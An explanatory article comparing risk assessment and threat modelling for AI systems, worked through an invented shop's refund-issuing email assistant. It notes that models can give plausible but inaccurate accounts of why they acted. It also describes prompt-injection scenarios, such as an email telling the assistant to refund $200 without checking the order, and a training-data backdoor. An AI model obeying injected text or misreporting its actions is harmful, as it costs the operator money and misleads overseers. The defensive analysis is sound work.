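# Risk assessment and threat modelling for AI systems: what each is for, who uses it and which comes first

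## What are a risk assessment and a threat model?

Risk assessments and threat models are both ways to identify what could go wrong with a system before it does. A risk assessment helps managers decide which possible harms to accept and which to spend money on reducing, while a threat model helps engineers find and remove the ways a design can fail. Both come from computer security and safety engineering, and organisations now apply them to AI systems, from simple chatbots to software that sends emails and moves money on a company's behalf.

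A risk assessment is the process of identifying risks, estimating them and comparing them with what the organisation will accept. It produces a judgement about each risk, usually based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the purpose as informing decision-makers. An assessment that nobody uses to make a decision therefore fails its purpose, even if the estimates are careful.

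Threat modelling is the analysis of a representation of a system to find what can go wrong and what to do about it. Its product is a threat model. The representation is usually a drawing, with boxes for the parts of the system and arrows for the data that moves between them. People sometimes mistake this drawing for the whole threat model, but it is only the start of the work, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough. People often do this without calling it threat modelling. *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a course text from the University of Wisconsin, gives the example of a traveller who lives 150 miles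 from the airport and thinks about traffic, roadworks and flat tyres before setting out.

### The basic terms

Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, a habit Khlaaf (2023) criticised in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Each word has its own meaning in the field it came from. A small hotel with an outdoor swimming pool can illustrate the differences. The pool has a fence around it, but the latch on the gate no longer catches.

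The water is a *hazard*, a source of potential harm, whether or not anyone intends that harm. It is still a hazard when the gate is shut. In *Hazard and Risk*, Ireland's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of a puddle on a floor. A barrier round the puddle reduces the risk but does not remove the hazard.

A *threat* is something that could go wrong with a system, usually through an attacker's action, before anyone has estimated how likely it is or how much harm it would do. At the hotel, for example, somebody might come in off the street at night, push the gate open and swim. Some security people use "threat" to mean the attacker, as Shostack + Associates note, while NIST's definition is broad enough to include a clerk's error, a failed disk and a flood. The first sense is more practical than NIST's, as long as "hazard" is available for events like the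 flood.

The broken latch is a *vulnerability*, a weakness in a system or process that lets a threat succeed. If nobody is responsible for checking the gate at closing time, that gap in the process is a second vulnerability, and a new latch will not fix it. NIST also looks for vulnerabilities in how an organisation governs itself and in its dependence on suppliers.

A *risk* is a possible harm together with an estimate of its likelihood and severity. "Someone could drown" becomes a risk in this sense once the pool's manager adds that a drowning at night seems to have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening in any year, and that the harm would be a death. Grazed knees are a separate risk at the same pool, trivial but occurring every week of the summer.

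Official definitions of risk differ too. HSA's definition mentions only likelihood, though the regulator adds severity when it explains how to rank risks. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report on how security teams should inform top management, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) adopt a phrase from the US federal budget office, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". That definition includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. A manager with a broken latch doesn't need to consider good outcomes, but does need to consider both likelihood and severity.

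A *control* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A new latch makes it less likely that anyone gets in, and a shallower pool would make a fall less serious. HSA ranks controls by type, from removing the hazard at the top to protective equipment at the bottom, so its first choice here would be to fill in the pool. AI papers also use the word in another sense. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, uses "control" for the ability to influence a system's behaviour, which includes adjusting or halting it.

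*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once controls are in place. After the hotel mends the latch, a determined teenager can still climb the fence. Whether the hotel should do more depends on its *risk appetite*, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Regulators may limit that choice. Under the test HSA describes for workplaces, an employer must reduce a risk further unless it can show that the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

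A *risk register* is an organisation's list of its risks, with each risk's rating, owner and treatment. Quinn and colleagues' template has twelve fields, including the description, likelihood, impact, response cost and current status. A shorter entry for the hotel pool might give the risk as drowning at night, the likelihood as rare, the impact as fatal, the response as replacing the latch for $150, the owner as the hotel manager and the status as open.

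The *risk owner* is the person with the authority to accept a risk or to pay for reducing it. At the pool, this is the manager, who can approve the repair, close the pool or leave things as they are. The attendant who noticed the latch and the locksmith do not have that authority. Job titles don't reliably show who the risk owner is. *Performing a security risk assessment*, the Government Security Group's UK guidance for teams that build digital public services, includes a sample register entry in which the "accountable" official and the "risk owner" hold different posts.

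A hotel could use both exercises. Someone who walks round the fence with a plan of the grounds, trying the gate and looking for places to climb, is doing threat modelling. A manager who compares spending on the gate's latch with everything else that needs money this month is relying on a risk assessment.

### Language models, AI agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each as a plausible continuation of everything before it. It learns to do this from very large amounts of writing. A company that uses a language model, called its operator, writes instructions for it ("you answer questions for our customers, you are polite, you follow this returns policy"), and the software then adds whatever the customer wrote. The model receives both as text. Training teaches it to give the operator's instructions more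 weight, but nothing inside the model reliably keeps them separate from the customer's words.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes in its definition that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and giving the details it needs. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then carries out the request, for example by making a payment, or refuses it.

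Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can put the text in an email, a web page, an attached document or anything else the model will read, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. By November 2025, these attacks were succeeding less often than before, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier update from the same review. Developers were also layering several safeguards to limit the damage if one failed. Even with a lower success rate, a company with many thousands of conversations a month still has to ask what happens when an attack works.

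### The shop's assistant

The example here is an online shop that has put an AI agent in charge of its customer emails. The shop, its staff and its figures are invented. The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* also uses an invented case, in which a fictional Department of Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Technologies plans an online service for grants and analysts mark fourteen threat events on a diagram of the service. An invented case lets a writer describe weaknesses in a way that few real companies would allow, but its numbers are not evidence of how often anything happens in real shops.

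The assistant answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 with each request to the refund tool. It handles 40,000 conversations a month.

In an ordinary conversation, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's software sends the model its standing instructions and the customer's email. The model requests the order record, and the lookup tool returns an order for one $35 kettle, delivered on Tuesday. The returns policy covers breakages, so the model requests a $35 refund. The payment system pays it, and the model writes a reply to tell the customer, without any member of staff having read any of it.

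The $200 limit applies to each call, not to each customer or each day, and only the system's design shows whether anything else limits the total. Forty thousand conversations a month is more than 1,300 a day, too many for a small team to read. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would occur about forty times a month.

Suppose another customer emails about a kettle and ends with a paragraph telling the assistant that the returns policy changed this morning and that it should refund $200 at once, without looking up the order. This is attempted prompt injection, and the possibility that it works is a threat. The vulnerability is that the assistant may act on a customer's claim about shop policy. The assistant's power to pay out money is a hazard even if every customer is honest, because the model can misread an order and refund the wrong amount. The $200 limit is a control, but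 it leaves a residual risk. To state that risk properly, someone must estimate how often such emails would succeed and what they would cost.

Four parties at the shop help deal with this. The engineers built the assistant, and they write its instructions, connect its tools and set its limit on refunds. The security lead knows how attackers work and runs the threat modelling. This division of labour follows Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, in which security specialists do the threat modelling and the team that builds the service contributes what it knows.

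The service owner is responsible for customer service as a whole and holds its budget. If a fix needs three weeks of engineering time, the service owner decides whether the shop will pay for it, which makes them the risk owner for most of what the assistant can do wrong. In the UK guidance on risk assessment, Government Security Group also makes the service owner accountable, alongside a more senior official.

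The board sits above the service owner and sets the shop's risk appetite. It has never seen the assistant's instructions and doesn't need to. Quinn and colleagues want senior leaders to state their risk appetite clearly and, where possible, to set measurable limits on what they will tolerate. The shop's board could usefully state how much money the shop is prepared to lose to wrong refunds in a month. The service owner could then compare an estimate with that limit, which would be impossible if the board said only "We take security seriously".

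The service owner, unlike the engineers, has the authority to accept a monthly loss from wrong refunds. But the owner will probably not know that a stranger's email can trigger a payment unless the engineers or the security lead say so.

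## How does a risk assessment of an AI system work, and whom does it serve?

The shop's service owner has to decide whether refund fraud through the assistant is worth spending money on. NIST's 2012 guide sets out a general procedure for such decisions. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but private companies may also use it and choose how formal or detailed to be. NIST lists no revision after the final version of September 2012, which came out about a decade before shops could hand their customer email to a language model. The procedure still works for an AI system because it deals with threats, weaknesses and harms in general terms, but the assessor has to supply everything specific to AI.

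### The steps in NIST's guide

The guide divides the work into four steps: preparing, conducting, communicating and maintaining the assessment. (A catalogue summary from NIST lists only three, because it leaves out communication.)

To *prepare*, the assessor writes down which decision the assessment will support, what it covers, what it assumes, where the information will come from and how the ratings will work. At the shop, the decision is whether to accept refund fraud for the coming year or pay to reduce it. The scope might include the assistant, the order records and the payment system, but leave out the warehouse. The assessor must also choose a starting point, such as the likely attackers, the known weaknesses or the harms the organisation most wants to avoid. NIST warns that this choice can bias the results, so that the assessor misses some risks, and suggests repeating the assessment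 from a second starting point.

To *conduct* the assessment, the assessor identifies who or what could cause harm, what events they could set off and which vulnerabilities would let those events succeed. The assessor then estimates how likely each event is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and combines the two into a level of risk. The guide calls these inputs risk factors. They include "predisposing conditions", circumstances that make harm more or less likely once an event has begun, such as a building's position on a flood plain. At the shop, one such condition is that anybody with an email account can write to the assistant.

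For an attack, likelihood has two parts: the chance that somebody tries, which depends on their abilities, aims and choice of target, and the chance that the attempt does harm. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining them. An organisation may use the higher of the two ratings, the lower or a weighted average, as long as it states its rule. Two careful teams can therefore reach different ratings from the same facts.

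The sample scales run from "very low" to "very high", and each word also has a range of numbers. "Moderate" covers 21 to 79 out of 100, more than half the scale. For accidents and errors, the words stand for frequencies, and "high" means between ten and a hundred times a year. For attacks, they stand only for phrases such as "highly likely". According to a footnote, these likelihoods are scores that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, rather than probabilities in the statistical sense.

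Suppose the shop's assessor thinks that dishonest customers are almost certain to try for refunds they are not owed ("very high"), but that any one attempt is unlikely to work ("low"). NIST's sample table for combining these gives an overall likelihood of "moderate". The loss of one refund is minor, so the impact is "low". The assessor then looks up both ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. With a row for each level of impact, NIST's sample matrix gives these levels of risk:

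| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very low** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| **Low** | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| **Moderate** | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **High** | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| **Very high** | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |

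Refund fraud comes out as a low risk.

The assessor then has to *communicate* the results and the assumptions behind them to the people who will act on them, in a briefing, report or dashboard. To *maintain* the assessment, somebody watches for changes in the risk factors and updates the ratings. The shop would need to reassess the risks if it raised the refund limit, replaced the model or gave the assistant a new tool.

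### The people who use it

An organisation can run this procedure at three levels. At the top level, an assessment covers the whole organisation and informs its policies and investments. For example, the shop's board might ask whether any department should let an AI agent move money. At the middle level, it covers a business process, such as customer service, including the people and suppliers that process depends on. At the lowest level, it covers a single system and helps the people responsible choose its controls.

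According to NIST, assessors have traditionally worked mostly at the lowest level and tend to miss risks that are easier to see at higher levels. An assessment of the assistant alone could overlook that the shop has let most of its human support team go, leaving too few people to answer customers if the assistant has to be switched off. Changing the assistant's software would not remove this risk to customer service as a whole.

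The guide lists many possible readers, from chief executives to software testers. "Risk assessments are an important tool for managers," said Ron Ross, who co-wrote it, when NIST released it. He explained that no organisation can protect everything to the highest degree, so managers need to know where to direct their attention. The result therefore has to let them compare unlike risks. The shop's service owner may be weighing refund fraud against a late delivery contract and a rise in postage, and has no use for a description of how the assistant assembles its prompts.

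### The first estimate for the shop

Managers compare things most easily in money, which a matrix does not provide. The other common method multiplies the number of times an event happens in a year by the cost each time. This gives an expected yearly loss, which a manager can compare directly with the price of a fix. NIST considers numerical methods the best support for weighing costs against benefits, though they can take more expert time than they are worth.

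The service owner works from the top down, starting with the harm, which is that the shop pays refunds it does not owe. According to the finance department's records, customers tricked staff into about ten such refunds in the year before the shop introduced the assistant. The average refund was $150, so the losses were about $1,500 a year, or $125 a month. Suppose the board has said the shop can bear $500 a month in refund fraud. The service owner accepts the risk, because the estimate is a quarter of that limit and even a week of an engineer's time would cost more than the whole year's losses.

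The decision goes into the risk register. Government Security Group's UK guidance suggests a standard sentence for describing each risk, which names the attacker, the event, the vulnerability and the consequence. It also suggests scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. In that style, the shop's entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk ID | 014 |
| Description | There is a risk that dishonest customers obtain refunds they are not owed by exploiting weak checks on claims, resulting in financial loss |
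| Threat | Dishonest customers |
| Type of event | Fraud |
| Asset | Shop's money |
| Component | Customer-service assistant |
| Impact | 1 (minor) |
| Likelihood | 5 (almost certain) |
| Severity | 5 out of 25 |
| Risk owner | Service owner |
| Status | Accepted; review in twelve months |

A register entry is only a summary. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, December 2025) recommends also keeping a longer "risk detail record" for each entry, with the risk's history and the analysis that produced the rating. The shop's record would show the calculation and the source of the figure of ten refunds.

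That source is the weak point, because the ten frauds happened to human staff, who could grow suspicious when a fourth report of a broken kettle came from the same address. The register's phrase "weak checks on claims" could describe almost any shop. The service owner did not consider that a customer's email could contain prompt injection, or that a refund can go out before any employee has seen the request. The calculation also left out the $200 limit, which applies to each call rather than to each customer. The owner did not ask whether the payment system compares a refund with the price of the order, or whether somebody who finds an email that works could send it a hundred times.

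These omissions matter because even a low rate of fraud could exceed the board's limit of $6,000 a year. At $150 each, 40 successful frauds would reach that limit. The assistant handles 480,000 conversations a year, so this is one fraud in every 12,000 conversations. The shop cannot tell from records of what happened to human staff whether the assistant's rate is above or below that, and it will need a new estimate once somebody has studied the design.

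### How reliable are risk matrices?

Better information about the assistant would improve either kind of estimate, but matrices can put risks in the wrong order even when the information is good. The standard criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox wrote that organisations use matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. By his analysis, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs fall into the same band even though one risk is far larger than the other.

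The matrix ranks some pairs of risks in reverse order, most often when likelihood falls as impact rises. Choosing at random can then give a better ranking than the matrix. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its explanation of Cox's paper that this pattern is quite common, since many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

Even a matrix with only two bands on each side can rank a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. Suppose the bands divide at a 50% chance in a year and a loss of $50,000, and the maximum loss is $100,000. A risk is "low" if it falls in the lower band on both sides, "medium" if it falls in the upper band on one side and "high" if it does so on both. A 35% chance of losing $40,000 is then a low risk, with an expected loss of $14,000. A 5% chance of losing $70,000 is a medium risk, so a manager who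 follows the matrix deals with it first, although its expected loss is only $3,500.

In that example, the chance as a percentage and the loss in thousands of dollars add up to 75 for both risks. If every risk on the list followed the same rule, every medium risk would have a smaller expected loss than every low one. The matrix would then order all of those pairs wrongly, when a coin toss would get about half of them right. Real lists rarely follow such a neat rule, and a grid with five bands on each side makes finer distinctions, but risks can still fall on or near the boundary between two bands. On NIST's scale for accidents, ten a year is on the boundary between "moderate" and "high". NIST warns that where assessors put a borderline case can significantly change the order of priorities.

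For a system as busy as the shop's assistant, the more serious problem is in the "low" impact row of NIST's matrix, where the risk rating never rises above "low", however likely the event. If fraudsters took $1,500 from the shop every day instead of every year, an assessor who rated each $150 refund separately would still record a low risk. Under the guide, the assessor can avoid this by treating repeated harm as a single event and rating the total. But the assessor has to know that the harm could repeat, and nobody has yet looked up the facts about the shop's refund tool that would show whether it could.

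### Microsoft's objection to multiplying

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to threat modelling for AI, also bases an argument on scale. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood to decide which risks to deal with first. Microsoft considers this misleading for very large systems, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users all over the world. Multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood gives a small number, which makes the risk easier to dismiss.

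Part of this is a problem of units. "One in a million" is the chance per conversation, and the assessor should multiply it by the number of conversations before calling the event unlikely. At the shop, one in a million means about one event every two years. An expected yearly loss already includes this step because it uses yearly frequency. An assessor who correctly counts the thousands of daily failures in Microsoft's example will get a high frequency.

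Microsoft's objection is stronger for disasters. A one in a thousand chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10,000, but the shop could pay $10,000 without much difficulty, while losing $10 million would close it. Microsoft proposes that impact alone should set the priority and that likelihood should determine the kind of response. Severe failures then get attention however rare they are, perhaps through review by a person, while frequent failures need automatic controls that can keep up with them. If the assistant might occasionally send a customer's address to their violent former partner, the shop should deal with that before it worries about kettles, without waiting for an estimate of how often it would happen.

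The rule works less well for refund fraud. One wrong refund of $150 would rank near the bottom of the list for impact, but a very large number of them could do real damage. As with NIST's matrix, the assessor would have to rate the total instead of the single refund, so frequency would affect the priority again. The rule also doesn't help the shop choose between two severe risks when it can afford to deal with only one this year.

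### Shostack's case against quantification

Adam Shostack, the founder of Shostack + Associates, objects to putting numbers on security risks. Shostack (2025) wrote that security professionals accept risk management without question, in *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, the summary of a talk at a conference of the computing association USENIX. He asks which of the more than 200 risk management standards work and how anyone would know. He also doubts that estimating and reporting likelihood and impact would be an effective way to reduce either, even if a company could measure them.

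Shostack made the case more bluntly in November 2025, in a keynote to software security specialists in Washington. According to SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec*, he argued that nobody can properly measure the likelihood of an incident, or its impact before it happens, so a company that multiplies the two is multiplying guesses. Insurance and pensions can rely on statistics because they cover very large populations, but a company may suffer a particular kind of breach once or never. Many people in the audience raised a hand when Shostack asked who had used risk to quantify a security problem, but far fewer did when he asked whether they had had the data they needed. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that people commonly quantify risk without the data they need.

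Shostack also thinks that companies waste effort by separately working out answers to the same question. His example is the acceptable failure rate in a phishing test, in which an employer sends staff a fake scam email to see who falls for it. If companies' answers follow a bell curve, he argues, nearly half will be too lax and the rest too strict, so it would be cheaper for the industry to agree on one answer. This assumes that the right answer lies in the middle of the curve and is much the same for every company, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different rate from a garden centre.

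Shostack wants companies to look at what a fix costs, who would bear that cost and what the fix would achieve, instead of using risk scores. He also points to Microsoft, his former employer, which uses "bug bars", rules that rank software faults by severity without estimating how likely anyone is to exploit them. According to Shostack + Associates' *October Adam's New Thing!*, students who take the threat modelling training his firm sells almost always ask how to quantify risk, because they have a list of threats and want to know which to deal with first. Any alternative to risk scores also has to help them decide that.

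His position is less absolute than the keynote's advice to "stop doing risk". In the USENIX summary, he accepts that some companies should only reduce the effort they spend on risk assessment, and he wants researchers to study the accuracy, precision and cost of particular techniques. Seventeen years earlier, Cox had noted the shortage of such research on risk matrices.

### What defenders of numbers can reply

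One answer to Shostack is that he has only renamed risk management. Several years before his talks, the software industry group SAFECode (2018) argued that companies are already managing risk when they decide which faults they must fix, and used the bug bar as its example. This is true if "risk management" means any judgement about what matters most. But Shostack was attacking the narrower practice of calculating a number from likelihood and impact, and a company can rank faults by severity without doing that.

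A better answer is that much of the criticism is right, but the problem lies in the scales. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) draws on Cox and other critics to argue for more quantification, replacing scores with real quantities, ranges and probability distributions. A range shows how uncertain the assessor is, which a single score hides. In NIST's newer advice, Quinn and colleagues cover three-point estimates, which combine a low, a likely and a high figure, and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from such ranges to show how widely the results could vary.

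NIST cautions that numerical assessments lose much of their rigour when subjective judgements are hidden inside them, and this is as true of a range as of a single figure. For an event that has never happened, a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to be useful, and there Shostack's objection and Microsoft's rule about impact both make sense. Refund fraud is easier to estimate, because the shop handles enough conversations to count the cases it detects. But the count can go out of date quickly, because attackers change their methods when they meet a new control, and one person who finds a reliable trick can share it with thousands of others.

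An assessor also doesn't need a precise number, only enough information to tell whether the loss is above or below the limit. Suppose the service owner asks the security lead for a range to replace the figure of ten frauds. The security lead, who has not yet studied the assistant's design, will say only that the number is probably between five and 200 a year. At $150 each, the yearly loss is then between $750 and $30,000. The board's limit of $6,000 falls inside that range, so the service owner has no good basis for accepting the risk yet. The engineers could narrow the range in an afternoon by explaining what the payment system checks before it pays, which more careful arithmetic could not do.

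## How does a threat model of an AI system work, and whom does it serve?

The shop's security lead books two hours with the engineers to find out what the payment system checks before it pays. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at least two hours for a session. The group usually spends the first hour agreeing how the system works and the second finding threats and ways to deal with them. Microsoft also recommends inviting testers and the product owner, who can weigh security against business goals. The shop's equivalent of the product owner is the service owner, who is busy that afternoon.

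Practitioners disagree about who should do threat modelling. Government Security Group leaves it to specialists, while the Threat Modeling Manifesto says everyone should do it and warns against relying on a "hero" with a special gift. In a small company, both approaches bring the security lead and the engineers into much the same meeting, because the security lead knows how attackers work and only the engineers know what the refund tool does.

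The meeting follows the four questions of threat modelling: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it and whether it has done a good job. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that their wording developed between 2006 and 2014, and he asks people not to rephrase them. The phrase "working on", unlike "building", keeps the team focused on the part it is changing now, which is still easy to change. Unlike "How do we fix it?", the question "What are we going to do about it?" allows the team to accept a threat or drop a feature.

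### What are we working on?

For threat modelling, most teams draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system's components, its stores of data and the flows between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four types of element in the diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's control, and a process is a piece of running software. The team then adds trust boundaries, which are lines where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. Microsoft advises teams to consider at each boundary whether to check who is making a request and whether to treat the incoming data as untrusted.

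The shop's whiteboard shows the customer at the far left as an external entity. An arrow shows the customer's email crossing the first trust boundary, from the internet into the shop's systems, and reaching a process labelled "assistant software". This software reads the standing instructions and the returns policy from a data store, combines them with the email in a single prompt, and sends the prompt across a second trust boundary to the language model, run by another company.

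The model returns a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool. The assistant software passes tool requests on. One arrow leads to the lookup tool, which reads the order database. Another leads to the refund tool, which sends an instruction across a third boundary to the payment system. The last data store, the log, records the time and amount of each refund.

Microsoft advises teams to draw the system as it actually runs, not the simpler version in the design documents. The shop's design document shows an employee approving every refund, but the engineers dropped that step before launch because it kept customers waiting, so the team removes the employee from the diagram on the whiteboard.

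Drawing the refund tool also answers the security lead's question. The tool checks that the order number exists and that the amount is no more than $200, and the payment system then pays whatever the tool sends. Neither compares the refund with the price of the order, because the shop sometimes pays for return postage as well, and neither adds up earlier refunds on the same order. The engineers have known this since they wrote the code, but nobody had asked them.

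### What can go wrong?

Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that they did much better with some structure. Two of its employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, had already created a suitable structure in 1999. It is called STRIDE, and its letters stand for six categories of threat. A team checks each element of the diagram against all six. The category meanings below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the threats are the ones the shop's team writes down.

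| STRIDE category | Meaning | Threat to the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | T1: Somebody writes in as another customer and asks about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | T2: Somebody edits the returns policy that goes into every prompt |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | T3: A customer denies asking for a refund, and the log cannot link the payment to an email |
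| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | T4: Text in an email makes the assistant send one customer's address to another |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable to its users | T5: Somebody sends thousands of long emails, and real customers wait for hours |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | T6: Text in a customer's email makes the assistant pay refunds that the shop does not owe |

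Working from categories is risky because the table looks complete once every row has an entry. Microsoft recommends STRIDE mainly to novices and warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would notice. It suggests writing down the design's assumptions and asking what happens if they are false. One assumption in the assistant's design is that it will read and answer customers' emails but never follow instructions in them.

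*ASTRIDE* (2025) calls STRIDE poorly equipped for AI agents and offers an extended version with software that reads a diagram and predicts the threats. Novack, in *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, writes that some security staff see nothing new in AI while others want entirely new methods, and places the truth somewhere in between. At the shop, STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" describes T6 well, but a team would write T6 down only if someone already knew, from a source other than STRIDE, that a language model can act on text in an email.

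### What AI changes

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that engineers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website lets the database run them. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database cannot run the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate channel for commands. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Shostack (2026) calls it "currently unsolvable" in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper from July.

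In the shop's diagram, this means the boundary between the internet and the shop's systems gives little protection once an email has crossed it, because the returns policy and a stranger's message end up in the same prompt. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary.

A model's outputs also vary between runs, so the same email can fail once and succeed later, and a few clean tests are poor evidence that an attack won't work. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of working, independently of the others. A tester who sends the email 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successful attack, while an attacker who sends it 200 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

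A model's tools determine how much harm a successful attack can do. An attacker could make a chatbot with no tools write something embarrassing, but could make the shop's assistant pay out money. David C suggests judging the impact by imagining the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. Memory can increase the harm. The assistant starts each conversation afresh, but if it kept notes on customers, a false note planted in March could still affect refunds in June. Models can also misuse their tools when nobody is attacking them, and Microsoft wants teams to include such accidents in their threat models.

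### Is a catalogue of AI attacks worth the effort?

A team that has never attacked a language model can look up how others have done it in ATLAS, a catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. ATLAS sorts attacks on AI by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage of an attack) and technique (how they do it), and includes case studies and mitigations. It held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and about 170 of the two combined by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

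*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS's work to cover more attacks on agents and language models, and its move to monthly releases. ATLAS grades techniques by the strength of the evidence, starting with those that have worked only in research, and users can filter by grade. They can also shorten the list by asking what access an attacker has to the model. The shop's attackers can send emails but cannot get at the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so the security lead can skip every technique that requires access to the weights.

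The consultancy Thoughtworks argues for the catalogue in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), saying that in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

Shostack's firm has found in its work with clients that AI threat catalogues put engineers off. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy describes engineers who spend an afternoon on one and keep finding things they already knew from STRIDE. She says the catalogues take a lot of training, repeat ordinary security work and produce findings that are academic or that nobody can act on. Shostack made the same complaint at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026).

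His alternative is PHANTOM-B, a list of eight prompts short enough for a wallet card. Put as questions for a team that uses somebody else's model, they are roughly these:

- Prompt injection: how could somebody get instructions into the model's input?
- Hallucination: what happens when the output is false?
- Anthropomorphisation: are we treating the model as if it were a person?
- Non-explainability: when will we have to justify an output, and to whom?
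- Training issues: what if the training data was bad, by accident or on purpose?
- Over-reliance: what can the model do without anybody checking?
- Missing security engineering: did we do the ordinary security work?
- Biases: which does the model have, and can we accept them in this use?

Shostack intends these as prompts for finding threats, not as categories for sorting them. STRIDE still applies to the whole diagram, while PHANTOM-B applies only to the language model and the software that calls it. He leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he says a team can apply the list in under an hour.

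At the shop, the question about over-reliance leads to the refund tool. The question about non-explainability makes T3 more urgent, since a model asked why it paid a refund will give a plausible story, not an accurate account of the cause. The question about anthropomorphisation reveals a problem with an engineer's proposal to add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it never to refund anybody twice. An employee would probably obey that rule, but Shostack cautions that a model may not respond to it as a person would.

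The white paper compares PHANTOM-B, Shostack's own list, with its rivals. He rates PHANTOM-B as low-effort to learn and use. He rates ATLAS as high-effort on both counts, and judges that only a medium share of its threats are specific to AI. These ratings are his own judgement, and the paper has no figures on how many threats teams found with each tool or how long they took.

Even so, the shop's case supports part of his complaint. The lack of a total limit on refunds is an ordinary design flaw, which a dishonest employee could have exploited before the assistant existed. Only the step in which an email steers the model is specific to AI. But two words on a wallet card won't teach a newcomer how prompt injection works in practice, and Shostack rates PHANTOM-B low for detail and ATLAS high. For a company of this size, it makes sense to start with STRIDE and the eight prompts, then look up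 in ATLAS only the attacks that the diagram shows are possible.

### Starting from assets

The growth of the catalogues is also a problem, because somebody has to compare each new attack with the system. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by three Intel researchers (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), calls the usual method top-down. The defender takes one attack from a source such as ATLAS, looks for a place in the product where each of its steps could happen, and starts again for the next attack. The defender also needs to see inside systems that belong to other companies, such as the company that trained the model.

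They propose working from the bottom up, beginning with the assets, the things of value that need protection:

1. List the AI assets at each stage, such as the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.
2. For each asset, write down what an attacker could gain through the system's vulnerabilities: the ability to read it, change it or merely add to it.
3. For components from outside, write down what an attacker might already have done to them, and justify any limits on that assumption from the supplier's reputation or records of where the component came from.
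4. Break each known attack down into the abilities it requires.
5. Treat an attack as possible only if the attacker could gain every ability it requires.

The Intel researchers illustrate this with a backdoor attack on a filter that blocks offensive adverts. The attacker plants images with a hidden pattern in the training data, so that the filter learns to pass anything containing that pattern. The attack works only if the attacker can both add to the training data and submit adverts containing the pattern.

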